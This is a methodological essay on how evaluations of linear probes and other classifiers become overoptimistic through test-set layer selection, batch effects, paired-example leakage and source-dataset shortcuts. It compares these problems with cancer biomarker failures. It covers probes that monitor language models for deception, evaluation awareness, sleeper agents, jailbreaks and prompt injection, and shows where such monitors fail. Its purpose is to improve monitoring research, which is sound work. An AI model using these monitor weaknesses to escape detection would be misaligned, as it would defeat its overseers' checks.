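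With the real labels, Boulesteix and Strobl reduced the number of samples to as little as 60% of the original, and the lowest error stayed at about 12% to 13% for colon and 5% to 6% for prostate. Each classifier gets worse with less data, but its error estimate also becomes noisier, which tends to lower the minimum of the 124 estimates. The two effects roughly cancelled, so someone who sees only the best score cannot tell that a study was too small.

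They first recommend validating on untouched data, which they thought practical with about 150 samples or more. Nested cross-validation accounts for tuning a single method, but they thought using it to choose among methods as well would take too much computation to recommend. Computation is less of a problem for linear probes, which are quick to fit once the activations are saved. Where no fresh data exist, they suggest publishing the lowest error alongside the median of the lowest errors obtained with shuffled labels. For the colon data, this would mean reporting that gene expression reduced the error from 31% to 11%.

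### The choices behind a probe

Besides the layer and the token position, a probe builder makes other choices of this kind. The contrast prompts, such as the two answers to "Are you a helpful AI?" in Anthropic's sleeper-agent detector, determine the probe's direction. The random seed sets the starting weights of a neural-network probe, so different seeds may produce different trained probes. The seed hardly matters for logistic regression with a ridge penalty, which has a single best solution. Setting the threshold on the test transcripts makes the recall and false positive rate look better than they will be in use.

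The closest parallel to picking genes is picking features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation using thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Someone who ranks 16,000 features using all the labelled transcripts, keeps the best ten and then cross-validates only the weights makes the same error that was made with microarrays.

Choosing a layer is much milder. There are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick six genes from 6,000, and a large model may have 80 layers. But 80 candidates are enough to mislead on a small test set. If a score carries no information about the label, its AUROC on n₁ positive and n₂ negative examples averages 0.5, with a standard error of

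SE = √( (n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁n₂) )

With 20 examples per class, this is √(41/4,800), or about 0.092. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 2.43 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 80 useless probes would have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.43 × 0.092 = 0.72. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The last row could represent probes at six token positions in each of 80 layers.

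| Independent useless candidates | 20 test examples per class | 200 per class | 2,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 480 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Real layers are not independent, because each one adds something to the numbers it receives and passes the sum on. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore tend to make the same mistakes. If 80 layers behaved like ten independent candidates, the best useless probe would average 0.64. The optimism also shrinks when one layer is clearly better than the rest, because luck then has little effect on which layer is selected.

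Several recent studies measured how much choosing a setting on test data inflates accuracy by also choosing it on separate data. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, picking the best layer by its test score inflated accuracy by an average of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. An earlier version of the analysis in *GateWatch* (2026), a paper on low-compute monitors for language models, had picked each method's settings by test performance. Switching to validation data lowered mean accuracy over 24 tasks by 0.22 percentage points for a probe on the best single component of the model and by 0.94 points for a probe on 16,000 sparse-autoencoder features. Because the sparse-autoencoder probe had gained more from the test data, the switch also increased the number of tasks on which the single-component probe won from 17 to 21.

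The largest effects come from outside language models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) probed models of brain recordings and found that choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In nine of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer scored higher than the model's final output when the layer was chosen on test data, but lower when it was chosen on validation data. An inflation of a few hundredths seldom changes whether a probe works, but it can easily reverse a conclusion about which layer is best.

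Layer choice can also hide a failure to generalise. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* chose the layer of its truth probes separately for each style of medical writing, by AUROC on the same held-out facts used for the reported scores. In its comparison of selection rules, the average drop in AUROC from textbook sentences to other styles was 0.080 when the layer choice could use all four styles, and 0.160 when it used textbook sentences alone. A developer who does not know what style of text the probe will be used on cannot choose a layer for that style, so the larger drop is the relevant one.

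### How recent probe studies choose

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose among 32 layers for probes of deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They ran five-fold cross-validation on the training data, keeping both members of each contrast pair in the same fold, and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. They did not use the test examples to choose layers, so the choice could not inflate the test scores. Consistent with this, the probe type used for the selection scored 1.000, 0.949 and 0.940 for the three behaviours in cross-validation at the chosen layers, and 1.000, 0.962 and 0.928 on held-out examples of the same kind.

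The method has two weaknesses, neither of which is selection bias. First, Bajwa and Poesio selected layers with a difference-of-means probe and then compared it with logistic regression at the same layers, which they acknowledge slightly favours the difference-of-means probe. Second, for deception, every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so the training data offered almost no reason to prefer layer 12. The same difference-of-means probe scored only 0.654 on a dataset of characters with an incentive to lie. Cross-validation on the training data cannot identify the layer that would do best on different data.

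In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used overlapping data to select layers and compute their headline score. For each of six datasets, they trained a probe at each of a model's 80 layers, 480 probes in all, to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. They then kept the layer with the highest AUROC for each dataset on 400 prompts from the "stages_oversight" collection. The AUROCs they report, including 0.816 for the probe they later used, come from that same collection. They also compared this probe with random directions, which scored 0.517, but only at the layer already chosen. For a matching control, they would also have had to choose the best of the 80 layers for the random directions.

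The overlap cannot explain the result. If the 400 prompts are split about evenly between the two classes, the best of 80 independent useless scores would average about 0.57, far below 0.816. The probe would probably score a little lower on new prompts of this kind. Another of the six probes, which scored 0.829, may have been tested partly on its own training prompts. Those 280 prompts are a 70% portion of "stages_oversight", and 280 is exactly 70% of 400, so the 400 test prompts may be the whole dataset. Nguyen and colleagues preferred the 0.816 probe, which they had trained on different questions. They kept the layer and threshold from "stages_oversight" when they tested on other datasets, such as school mathematics problems and real user queries, so those tests do not share the problem, although the results did influence which of the six probes they preferred.

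Even when researchers choose a layer on separate data, that data may contain too few unsafe responses to inform the choice. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied directions that make a model more or less likely to propose harmful tool calls, such as filtering out job candidates from poor neighbourhoods. They used separate families of scenarios for fitting the directions, choosing the layer, setting the strength and final testing. To choose the layer, they trained a probe at each one and compared balanced accuracy, the average of recall on unsafe responses and recall on safe ones. For Qwen3.5-9B, the data for this choice contained 2,560 responses, of which two were unsafe, both from the same scenario family.

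Half of the selection criterion, balanced accuracy, depends on whether a probe catches neither, one or both of the two unsafe responses. The winning layer had a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, but its plain accuracy was 93.8%, lower than the 99.9% from always answering "safe". When Bonás and colleagues resampled the 11 scenario families to measure uncertainty, 35% of the resamples contained no unsafe response. They say that the layer choice for Qwen is unreliable and that their confidence intervals do not account for it.

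The choice of layer still does not bias the final result upwards, because the test scenarios were not used to make it. A poor layer would most likely have weakened the intervention. Applying the direction at the chosen layer raised harmful calls on the test scenarios from 0 of 800 responses to 609 of 796. The remaining doubt is that the test scenarios had already appeared in earlier rounds of screening, so they were not entirely new to the researchers.

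*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shows a sound approach for a small probe dataset. The researchers trained probes on 100 prompts, with 8,192 numbers per activation, to predict how a model would respond to a conflict between values. They used an inner cross-validation to choose the ridge penalty in each round, and they reran the entire procedure on 200 sets of shuffled labels for every layer they examined, which gave each layer its own baseline. A claim about the best layer would need a baseline that also takes the best layer from each shuffle.

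Some studies also report a result selected on the test data and label it as such. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) chose layers on validation data and separately reported an "oracle" score for the layer that did best on the test data, stating that this is not a valid way to select a layer. The difference between the two scores is the most that a better selection method could gain.

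Google's cyberattack probes for Gemini show how large that difference can be. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest error on validation data and reported its error on test data. The two sets share no prompts and contain different kinds of prompts. For example, the harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity were all about coding in the test set, but none were in the validation set. Compared with taking the median seed, this selection reduced the test loss, a weighted average of error rates, by 0.008 on average and by only 0.003 for the median design. Changing the design reduced the loss much more, from 0.064 for the standard linear probe to 0.025 for the best alternative.

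The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one chosen on validation data. If the team had reported the best test seed, its probes would have looked considerably stronger, with no reason to expect the advantage to last. The team also set thresholds using only validation data. It was less strict about probe design, comparing 13 variants on the test data before naming one its "selected probe" for further experiments. That variant had a test error of 2.64%, and the team passed over a similar variant with 2.50% because its error was more uncertain. Since the team did not simply choose the variant with the lowest error, the selected probe's reported error is probably only slightly optimistic, but an unbiased estimate would require test data not used in the comparison.

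## Batch effects, paired examples and signs of the source dataset

Nested cross-validation removes the optimistic bias that comes from using test examples to choose genes or layers. But the training and test examples still come from one collection, so they share any peculiarity of that collection. Suppose a hospital keeps blood from cancer patients in one freezer and blood from healthy volunteers in another, and one freezer runs slightly warm. A classifier that detects the effect of warmer storage will diagnose every held-out sample correctly, but it will fail at a hospital that stores all its samples the same way. Biologists use the term "batch effects" for differences that come from how samples were collected or processed. Probe datasets are prone to them because researchers often take positive and negative examples from different sources.

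### How much a batch effect can contribute

A classifier that has learned only the batch can score very well. Suppose a share a of the positive examples and a share b of the negative ones come from source A, and the rest come from source B. A classifier that gives every example from A a high score and every example from B a low one has

AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

If source A supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, a classifier that uses only the source has an AUROC of 0.90. A random split leaves these shares about the same in the training and test sets, so cross-validation will also give about 0.90. This AUROC doesn't depend on the number of examples, and collecting more data with the same imbalance only makes the difference between the sources easier to learn.

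A batch effect can also spoil a classifier that has found a real signal. In the toy model of the difference-of-means probe, with a signal of length m = 1 and unlimited training examples, accuracy is 84%. Suppose a batch effect shifts every example from source A by six units in a direction unrelated to the signal, and A supplies 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. The gap between the class averages then consists of 2 units of signal and 4.8 units of shift, and accuracy on held-out examples rises to 90%. On new examples that all come from one source, accuracy is about 50%. Resetting the threshold for that source raises it only to 65%, because the probe puts most of its weight on the direction of the shift, which contains only noise within a single source.

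### The blood test for ovarian cancer

Doctors find most ovarian cancers late, when about 35% of patients survive for five years, compared with more than 90% at stage I. Petricoin, Ardekani and colleagues (2002), in *Use of proteomic patterns in serum to identify ovarian cancer*, looked for an early test based on proteins in blood serum. They used a mass spectrometer to measure the intensity of charged fragments from each sample at 15,200 mass-to-charge ratios. A search algorithm tried combinations of these values on 100 women, half of them with cancer, and found five values that separated the two groups perfectly. On 116 further samples, the pattern correctly classified all 50 cancers, including 18 at stage I, and 63 of 66 controls.

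None of those 116 samples had been used to choose the five values, and the machine's operators did not know which samples came from patients with cancer. The study therefore avoided the selection bias that had spoiled many gene-expression results. The group posted the data from this study and two later experiments online, and Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004) checked all three datasets in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*.

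In the first experiment, the problem was the 17 control samples from women with benign diseases, which came from a different clinic than the other controls. The algorithm could label a sample "new cluster" if it resembled neither cancers nor healthy women, and for a control this counted as a correct answer. Baggerly and colleagues found that the benign samples looked unlike everything else in the first experiment and very much like the samples in the second, which the laboratory had run on a different type of chip. They concluded that the laboratory had changed its protocol partway through. If so, about a quarter of the controls may have counted as successes because of how the laboratory handled them. Yet Petricoin and colleagues had written that they ran cancers and controls intermingled on the same chips.

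The third experiment, with 253 new samples, gave stronger evidence. The intensity at a single mass-to-charge value correctly classified 238 of them, but the same value did not separate cancers from controls in the second experiment. Two other values, 2.79 and 245.2, separated the third dataset perfectly. The machine's readings are unstable at both values, and 2.79 is far too low for even a single amino acid. Because this region should contain only noise, the perfect separation suggests that the cancers and controls went through the machine differently, which would affect the other 15,000 values as well.

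The test's developers replied that they had mixed cases and controls on every chip, that very light molecules might carry real biological information, and that another group had found 18 values in the second dataset that also perfectly separated cases from controls in the third. Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007), in *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, answered that the developers themselves now stated on their website that the samples in the third experiment "were not randomized". They also showed that the third dataset was so easy to classify that 18 values picked at random did almost as well. For 13 of the 18 published values, the group with more of the protein in one dataset had less of it in the other. In a later experiment on a better machine, the laboratory ran all the controls before the cancers, and the machine broke down during the experiment.

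This does not prove that an artefact produced the original 50 out of 50. Baggerly and colleagues could not reproduce that result because the posted data had been irreversibly corrected. But the later datasets were supposed to confirm the test, and they could not do so because cancer status and processing varied together. A company had planned to sell the test by early 2004, but according to *Lessons from controversy* (Ransohoff, 2005), doubts about its reliability delayed the launch. The developer told MDedge, a medical news site, that the dispute would not affect the test's progress.

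### Microbial DNA in tumours

Artefacts in the data can mislead a classifier even when the sample is large. In 2020 Poore, Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbes in sequencing data from more than 10,000 cancer patients could distinguish many types of cancer with high accuracy. In 2023 Gihawi, Salzberg and colleagues re-examined the data and found two faults. Much of the supposedly microbial DNA was human, partly because human sequences had contaminated the reference genomes used to recognise microbes. Normalisation, a step meant to remove batch effects, had also given different types of cancer different values even for microbes that were almost entirely absent from the raw data. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024.

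A correction can create a difference between samples even when their counts are all zero. One common step in sequencing studies converts a count of r, in a sample with R reads in total, to log((r + 0.5)/(R + 1)), where the 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero. A microbe with no reads then gets the value log(0.5/(R + 1)), which depends only on how deeply the laboratory sequenced the sample. If laboratories sequenced one cancer more deeply than another, the absent microbe will seem to distinguish them, including in every held-out fold.

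### Pairs split between training and test

The same fault can occur outside biology. Probe builders try to prevent it by writing examples in pairs that share a topic and differ only in the property of interest, so that the topic doesn't predict the label. But pairing creates a new problem when they split the data.

Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on 852 activations to detect when a passage contradicts information already stored in a model. Each example came in two versions, one with a contradiction and one without. Under a random split, which often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far worse than guessing. When the split kept both versions together, it was 0.56.

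The score is low because two versions of one passage produce similar activations, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit 852 examples almost individually. The training example closest to a test example is the other version of the same passage, which has the opposite label, so the probe tends to give the wrong answer. A researcher who sees an accuracy of 0.244 can at least tell that something is wrong. If related examples share a label, as five rewordings of the same lie would, the same mechanism raises the score, and the researcher gets no warning.

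Yen's data had a confound similar to the one in the ovarian data. Yen wanted to compare claims that contradict a source text with claims that only add details to it, but 157 of the 158 claims that added details came from one of two versions of the source texts. Probes trained to identify the version did so perfectly at every layer, so a probe could have used the version to tell the two kinds of claim apart. Yen therefore discarded the comparison. In tests on a second model, Mistral 7B, the software mistakenly inserted two start-of-text markers instead of one, and the probe scored 0.534, close to chance. Correcting the error changed both the selected layer and the score.

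Leakage between related examples sometimes has little effect. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five language models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two copies almost perfectly. Keeping all examples of a question in the same fold lowered the AUROC by at most 0.0192, and by less than 0.007 in most models, so shared questions do not explain the near-perfect separation.

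A larger problem with the study is that all the "honest" activations came from one copy of the model and all the "dishonest" ones from the other, so a probe only had to recognise the copy. Zolfaghari partly addresses this by testing how easily probes can tell copies apart when honesty isn't involved, using two more copies fine-tuned on arbitrary subsets of data with no difference in honesty. Probes distinguished these with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards. This control suffered from leakage between near-identical activations until Zolfaghari grouped them. The direction that separated the arbitrary copies was almost at right angles to the "honesty" direction, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. This evidence is weak because any two fine-tuned copies probably differ in a direction of their own, and unrelated directions in a space with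 thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

Probes on the original models' activations, before any fine-tuning, separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84, which is better evidence of how much the answers themselves contribute. Another of Zolfaghari's tests is hard to interpret because the trained direction scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions, although probes trained on the same questions scored 0.91 to 1.00 on exam questions about different subjects. A paraphrase changes a question less than a new subject does, so something besides the wording may have differed in the paraphrase test.

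### Evaluation awareness and exam format

Evaluation-awareness probes such as Nguyen and colleagues' are trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. The two also differ in format, since benchmark questions often have lettered answer options. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by collecting prompts for all four combinations of the two. The user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and another language model rewrote some of them as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The informal "evaluation" prompts were opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about dialogue.

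Devbunova trained a standard probe on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, matched for length, and a balanced probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Intended label | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
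| User requests | deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had practically no effect. Small mistakes in preparing the prompts had a larger effect. The rewriting model had sometimes filled in an answer, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation until Devbunova removed these answers.

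The 94.5% shows that a standard probe's high score is evidence only of sensitivity to format. It does not show that the model lacks evaluation awareness, because a multiple-choice layout is a clue that a prompt comes from a test, and the model might rely on it too.

Devbunova concludes that the balanced probe learned the underlying concept, but the data don't establish this. The probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, and each source still had only one label. A probe that recognised the style of the rewriting model and of MuTual's dialogues would have done just as well. Training on three of the sources and testing on the fourth would be more informative. Neither probe classified any prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluation.

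### Harmful requests and their phrasing

Researchers who build probes for harmful prompts often take the harmful examples from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so that in the formula above a = 1 and b = 0. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained such probes on seven models. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets exceeded 98%. But probes whose harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions caught 0% to 7.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 15.2% of those in AdvBench.

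Random guessing would have caught half, so these probes had learned something that led them to the wrong answer. Grammar is a likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while the harmless training prompts and the harmful prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench are mostly instructions.

Wang and colleagues next had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, this rose to 83% to 100%. In a separate test, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

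The false alarms are good evidence that the probes depend on trigger words. The rephrasing result is weaker evidence than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their probes also labelled most unfamiliar *harmful* prompts harmless, so they may do this with almost any unfamiliar wording. Rephrasing the harmful originals would have been the natural control. Pair leakage may also have contributed to the false alarms. If some of the innocent prompts were edited versions of harmful training prompts, the probes could have given them the same labels as the originals. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, so they evidently had the relevant information and the probes had learned something easier.

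### Leaving out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can inflate cross-validation results when the training data come from many sources. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads while working, such as emails). Fomin assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that used the same system prompt. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless.

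A linear probe for malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation, but 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, where it was trained on 16 datasets and scored on the seventeenth. The chance that a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. For probes on three other models, AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.17. The drop did not appear on the official test sets, where the Llama probe scored 0.997, because those sets came from the same sources as the training data.

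Part of the drop may come from pooling. The 0.912 comes from ranking all the prompts together, although 17 different probes scored them and some of those probes may give higher scores overall than others. Accuracy within single datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell, but by very different amounts. On one dataset of prompt injections it went from 94.5% on the official test set to 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the injected instructions sit in the output of a tool, but only 42.8% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 2B, caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

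The activations contain information about a prompt's source dataset, which a probe could use as a shortcut. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time using sparse-autoencoder features and 89.1% using the raw activations, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. Fomin also checked which of the 50 most heavily weighted sparse-autoencoder features depended on a particular dataset. In Llama, 28% lost at least half their weight or changed sign when some dataset was left out, as did 44% in Gemma 3 27B.

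Whether these shortcuts cause the drop is less clear. Deleting the 14 dataset-dependent features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.001, because other features took over their work, and Fomin does not claim that they are the cause. A probe can also fail on a new dataset for an honest reason, namely that it has never seen that kind of attack. For someone deciding whether to rely on the probe, the distinction hardly matters, because cross-validation overstated its performance either way. It matters to someone trying to repair the probe, as Fomin did in seven ways:

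| Attempted repair | Change in leave-one-dataset-out accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples so that every dataset counts equally | −1.0 |
| A milder form of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
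| Deleting 22 dataset-dependent features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None of the repairs came close to closing the gap. The second failure is the most informative because removing 16 random directions had practically no effect, so the 16 that identify datasets must also have helped to detect attacks. The results varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of malicious emails and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin explains that signs of the dataset and signs of an attack partly overlap in the activations, so removing one damages the other.

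Leave-one-dataset-out testing can be too lenient. AdvBench and HarmBench contain similar requests, so leaving out only one lets the probe learn from the other. When Fomin left out both, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. About a tenth of the prompts were exact copies of prompts in other datasets. All the copies were harmless prompts, so the probes' accuracy on harmless datasets is probably slightly too high.

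### Which remedy catches which fault

Grouped splits, which keep related examples together, are the easiest precaution, but they don't stop a classifier from using signs of the source dataset when every source appears in both the training and test sets.

A balanced design removes the confound before anyone trains a classifier, by making a equal to b. For the ovarian test, this would have meant running cancer and control samples on the same chips in random order. For a probe, the same model, prompt template and writer should produce both the positive and the negative examples. But people can only balance the factors they think of. Zolfaghari held the training settings constant between the two copies of each model, but their activations would have differed even if both copies had learned from equally honest data.

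Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't require a list of possible confounders, because it varies everything that differs between datasets at once. It does require several datasets, ideally with both labels in each, and it predicts performance in use only if the datasets differ from one another about as much as real traffic will differ from them.

Researchers can also train a classifier on surface features alone and compare it with the probe. Wang and colleagues used a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, and it was usually more than 95% accurate on the same random splits where the probes exceeded 98%. Such counts are therefore enough for a high score on those splits, although this does not prove that the probes relied on them. The comparison can also help rule out a surface feature as the explanation for a probe's score. In Zolfaghari's data, the length of an answer predicted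 its label no better than chance, and the variety of its vocabulary gave an AUROC of at most 0.59.

Subtracting the surface classifier's contribution from the probe's score is risky because the estimate of that contribution can be noisy. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried a similar correction on probes meant to detect whether a model has been trained on a benchmark's test questions. These probes compare the suspect questions with a reference set that the model has not seen. If the reference questions are newer, they also differ in topic, and a classifier can separate the two sets without using the model at all. Braun estimated how much such differences contribute to accuracy at each layer and subtracted the estimate. But in four audits, the estimate varied across random splits by 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation in the test itself. Accounting for this variation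 raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, leaving no significant evidence of contamination.

Braun prefers to choose the reference set so that someone reading only the text could not tell which set a question came from. Only random assignment guarantees this, for example by adding a random half of the questions to a model's training data and withholding the rest. Most existing benchmarks have no such reference set, so researchers cannot yet apply Braun's method to them.

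## Failure to replicate on new patients and new datasets

A classifier that does well on its own data can fail on new data for two reasons. It may have overfitted, meaning that it learned accidents of its training sample, so it does badly even on new cases from the same source. Or the population may have changed, for instance because the new patients have had other treatments or the new prompts are longer. Two test scores can separate these causes. Overfitting lowers the score on cases held out at random from the original source, while a change of population causes a further drop on cases from elsewhere. Many cancer signatures failed on held-out cases from the original source, whereas deception probes usually pass that test but fail on cases from elsewhere.

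### Re-splitting seven cancer studies

In the early 2000s, researchers commonly divided their patients once, found a signature in one part and reported its errors on the other. Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005), in *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, examined how much the results depended on that division, using the seven largest published studies that had used microarrays to predict cancer patients' outcomes. Each study had at least 60 patients, according to Gynäkologie's *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose* (2005), and together they covered lymphoma, leukaemia, a brain tumour, and cancers of the breast, lung and liver. Michiels and colleagues divided each study's patients at random many times. Each time, they picked the 50 genes most closely related to outcome in the training part and counted the errors on the rest.

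In five of the seven studies, the classifiers did no better than chance. In all but one, the error rate fell as the training set grew, which suggests that the samples were too small. The published results were more optimistic than the re-analysis. A change of population cannot explain this difference, because the training and test patients came from the same study. In *Microarrays and molecular research*, a comment published alongside the paper, Ioannidis (2005) suggested that researchers had consciously or unconsciously reported a favourable split or method of analysis. He called for validation by completely independent teams, with several thousand patients in total.

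The re-analysis does not prove that the five signatures were worthless. Michiels and colleagues applied the same method to every study, and a modest effect is easy to miss in a small test group. Two years later, they wrote in *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* that the published breast cancer signatures did have some prognostic value.

That review also found that the gene lists were unstable. Michiels and colleagues drew 78 of the 97 patients in the study by van 't Veer and colleagues at random, 500 times, and each time listed the 50 genes most strongly related to outcome. Only 14 of the 70 published genes made the list in more than half of the draws, and so did ten genes outside the published signature. Across all the draws, 564 different genes appeared at least once. Many genes are about equally related to outcome, so swapping a few patients is enough to change their ranking.

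In *Outcome prediction in breast cancer*, a set of lecture slides, Van Vliet, Reyal and colleagues examined why published signatures share so few genes, using six breast cancer datasets with 947 patients in total. Signatures derived from single datasets overlapped by 1% on average. The overlap rose to 8% when each signature came from two pooled datasets and 13% when it came from three. Overlap was just as poor when patients with and without oestrogen receptors in their tumours were analysed separately, so a different mix of patients was an unlikely cause. They concluded that small samples were the most plausible cause. Pooling also made predictions more accurate for 11 of the 15 possible pairs of datasets.

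### How rarely anyone had tested new patients

Dupuy and Simon (2007), in *Critical Review of Published Microarray Studies for Cancer Outcome*, found 90 studies, published by the end of 2004, that related gene expression to the outcome of cancer. Of these, 59 had outcome data on fewer than 50 patients, and only five had data on 100 or more. Dupuy and Simon then checked the statistics of the 42 studies from 2004 and found at least one of three basic flaws in 21 of them:

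| Type of analysis | Studies from 2004 | Studies with the flaw | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding genes related to outcome | 23 | 9 | Inadequate or unclear protection against false positives |
| Grouping patients by gene expression | 28 | 13 | Choosing genes by outcome, then presenting the groups' link to outcome as a finding |
| Predicting outcome | 28 | 12 | Biased estimate of accuracy from faulty cross-validation |

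Some studies did several analyses, so a flaw in one did not necessarily invalidate the rest. Of the 28 prediction studies, 13 used cross-validation, and 12 of those had used the test patients' outcomes before testing, typically to select genes. The other 15 used a separate test set and avoided this mistake. But ten of those test sets were random portions of the original data, so only five of the 28 predictors had been tried on an external dataset or a new series of samples. The separate test sets had a median of 25 patients.

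### Overfitting or different patients

A study of bowel cancer that had spread to the liver shows overfitting without any change of population. In *Exploring Gene Expression Signatures for Predicting Disease Free Survival after Resection* (2012), Snoeren, van Hooff and colleagues tried to predict which patients would relapse within a year of having the liver tumours removed. They had expression profiles from 119 patients at a French and a Dutch hospital, and randomly assigned 75 to a training set and 44 to a validation set.

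The best signature, with 20 genes, predicted relapse in the training patients with high statistical significance but failed to predict it in the validation patients. Patients were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups differed only by chance. There was already reason for doubt in the training data, where the procedure used to find the signature had an area under the curve of 0.508 during the search, barely better than guessing. Three of five existing scores based on clinical facts, such as the size and number of tumours, did predict relapse in the same 119 patients, so it was not inherently unpredictable. With 44 validation patients, the study could have missed a weak genetic signal, but not one as strong as the training result implied.

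Snoeren and colleagues then looked for signatures within each hospital. The signature from the French hospital showed a promising trend, but the trend disappeared when they considered only patients who had received chemotherapy before surgery. Patients who relapsed early were more likely to have received it, and 875 genes differed in activity between treated and untreated patients, so the signature probably reflected the chemotherapy.

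Both causes may have affected the 70-gene breast cancer signature. The table lists the two estimates from the original patients that Simon compared in 2003 and the results of two later tests that *Interpretation of microarray data in cancer* reports. Each figure is the share of women who stayed free of metastases whom the signature correctly called low-risk.

| Test | Correctly called low-risk |
|---|---|
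| 44 original patients, incomplete validation | 73% |
| The same 44 patients, full cross-validation | 59% |
| 180 later patients, with and without metastases | 53% |
| 307 further patients, with and without metastases | 42% |

The signature still caught 93% and 90% of the women who relapsed in the two later groups, so it carried over to new patients, though with many false alarms. Of the total drop of 31 percentage points, 14 came from validating properly on the same women. The other 17 may partly reflect differences between the patients, but a figure based on 44 women is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Lymph node status does not explain the drop. The series that supplied the 180 women included some whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes, unlike the original patients, but the signature did better on the 180 than on the 307, whose lymph nodes were clear.

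Michiels and colleagues recommend validating a signature first on patients who meet the original study's criteria and only then on a broader population. In this order, a failure on the first test is probably due to overfitting, and a failure on only the second is probably due to the change in population.

### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Probe researchers have often tested on data from a different source, which most of the cancer studies in Dupuy and Simon's audit did not do. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained a probe on very simple contrasts. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then reads a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". The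 probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. It is not given the activations for the last five tokens, so it cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

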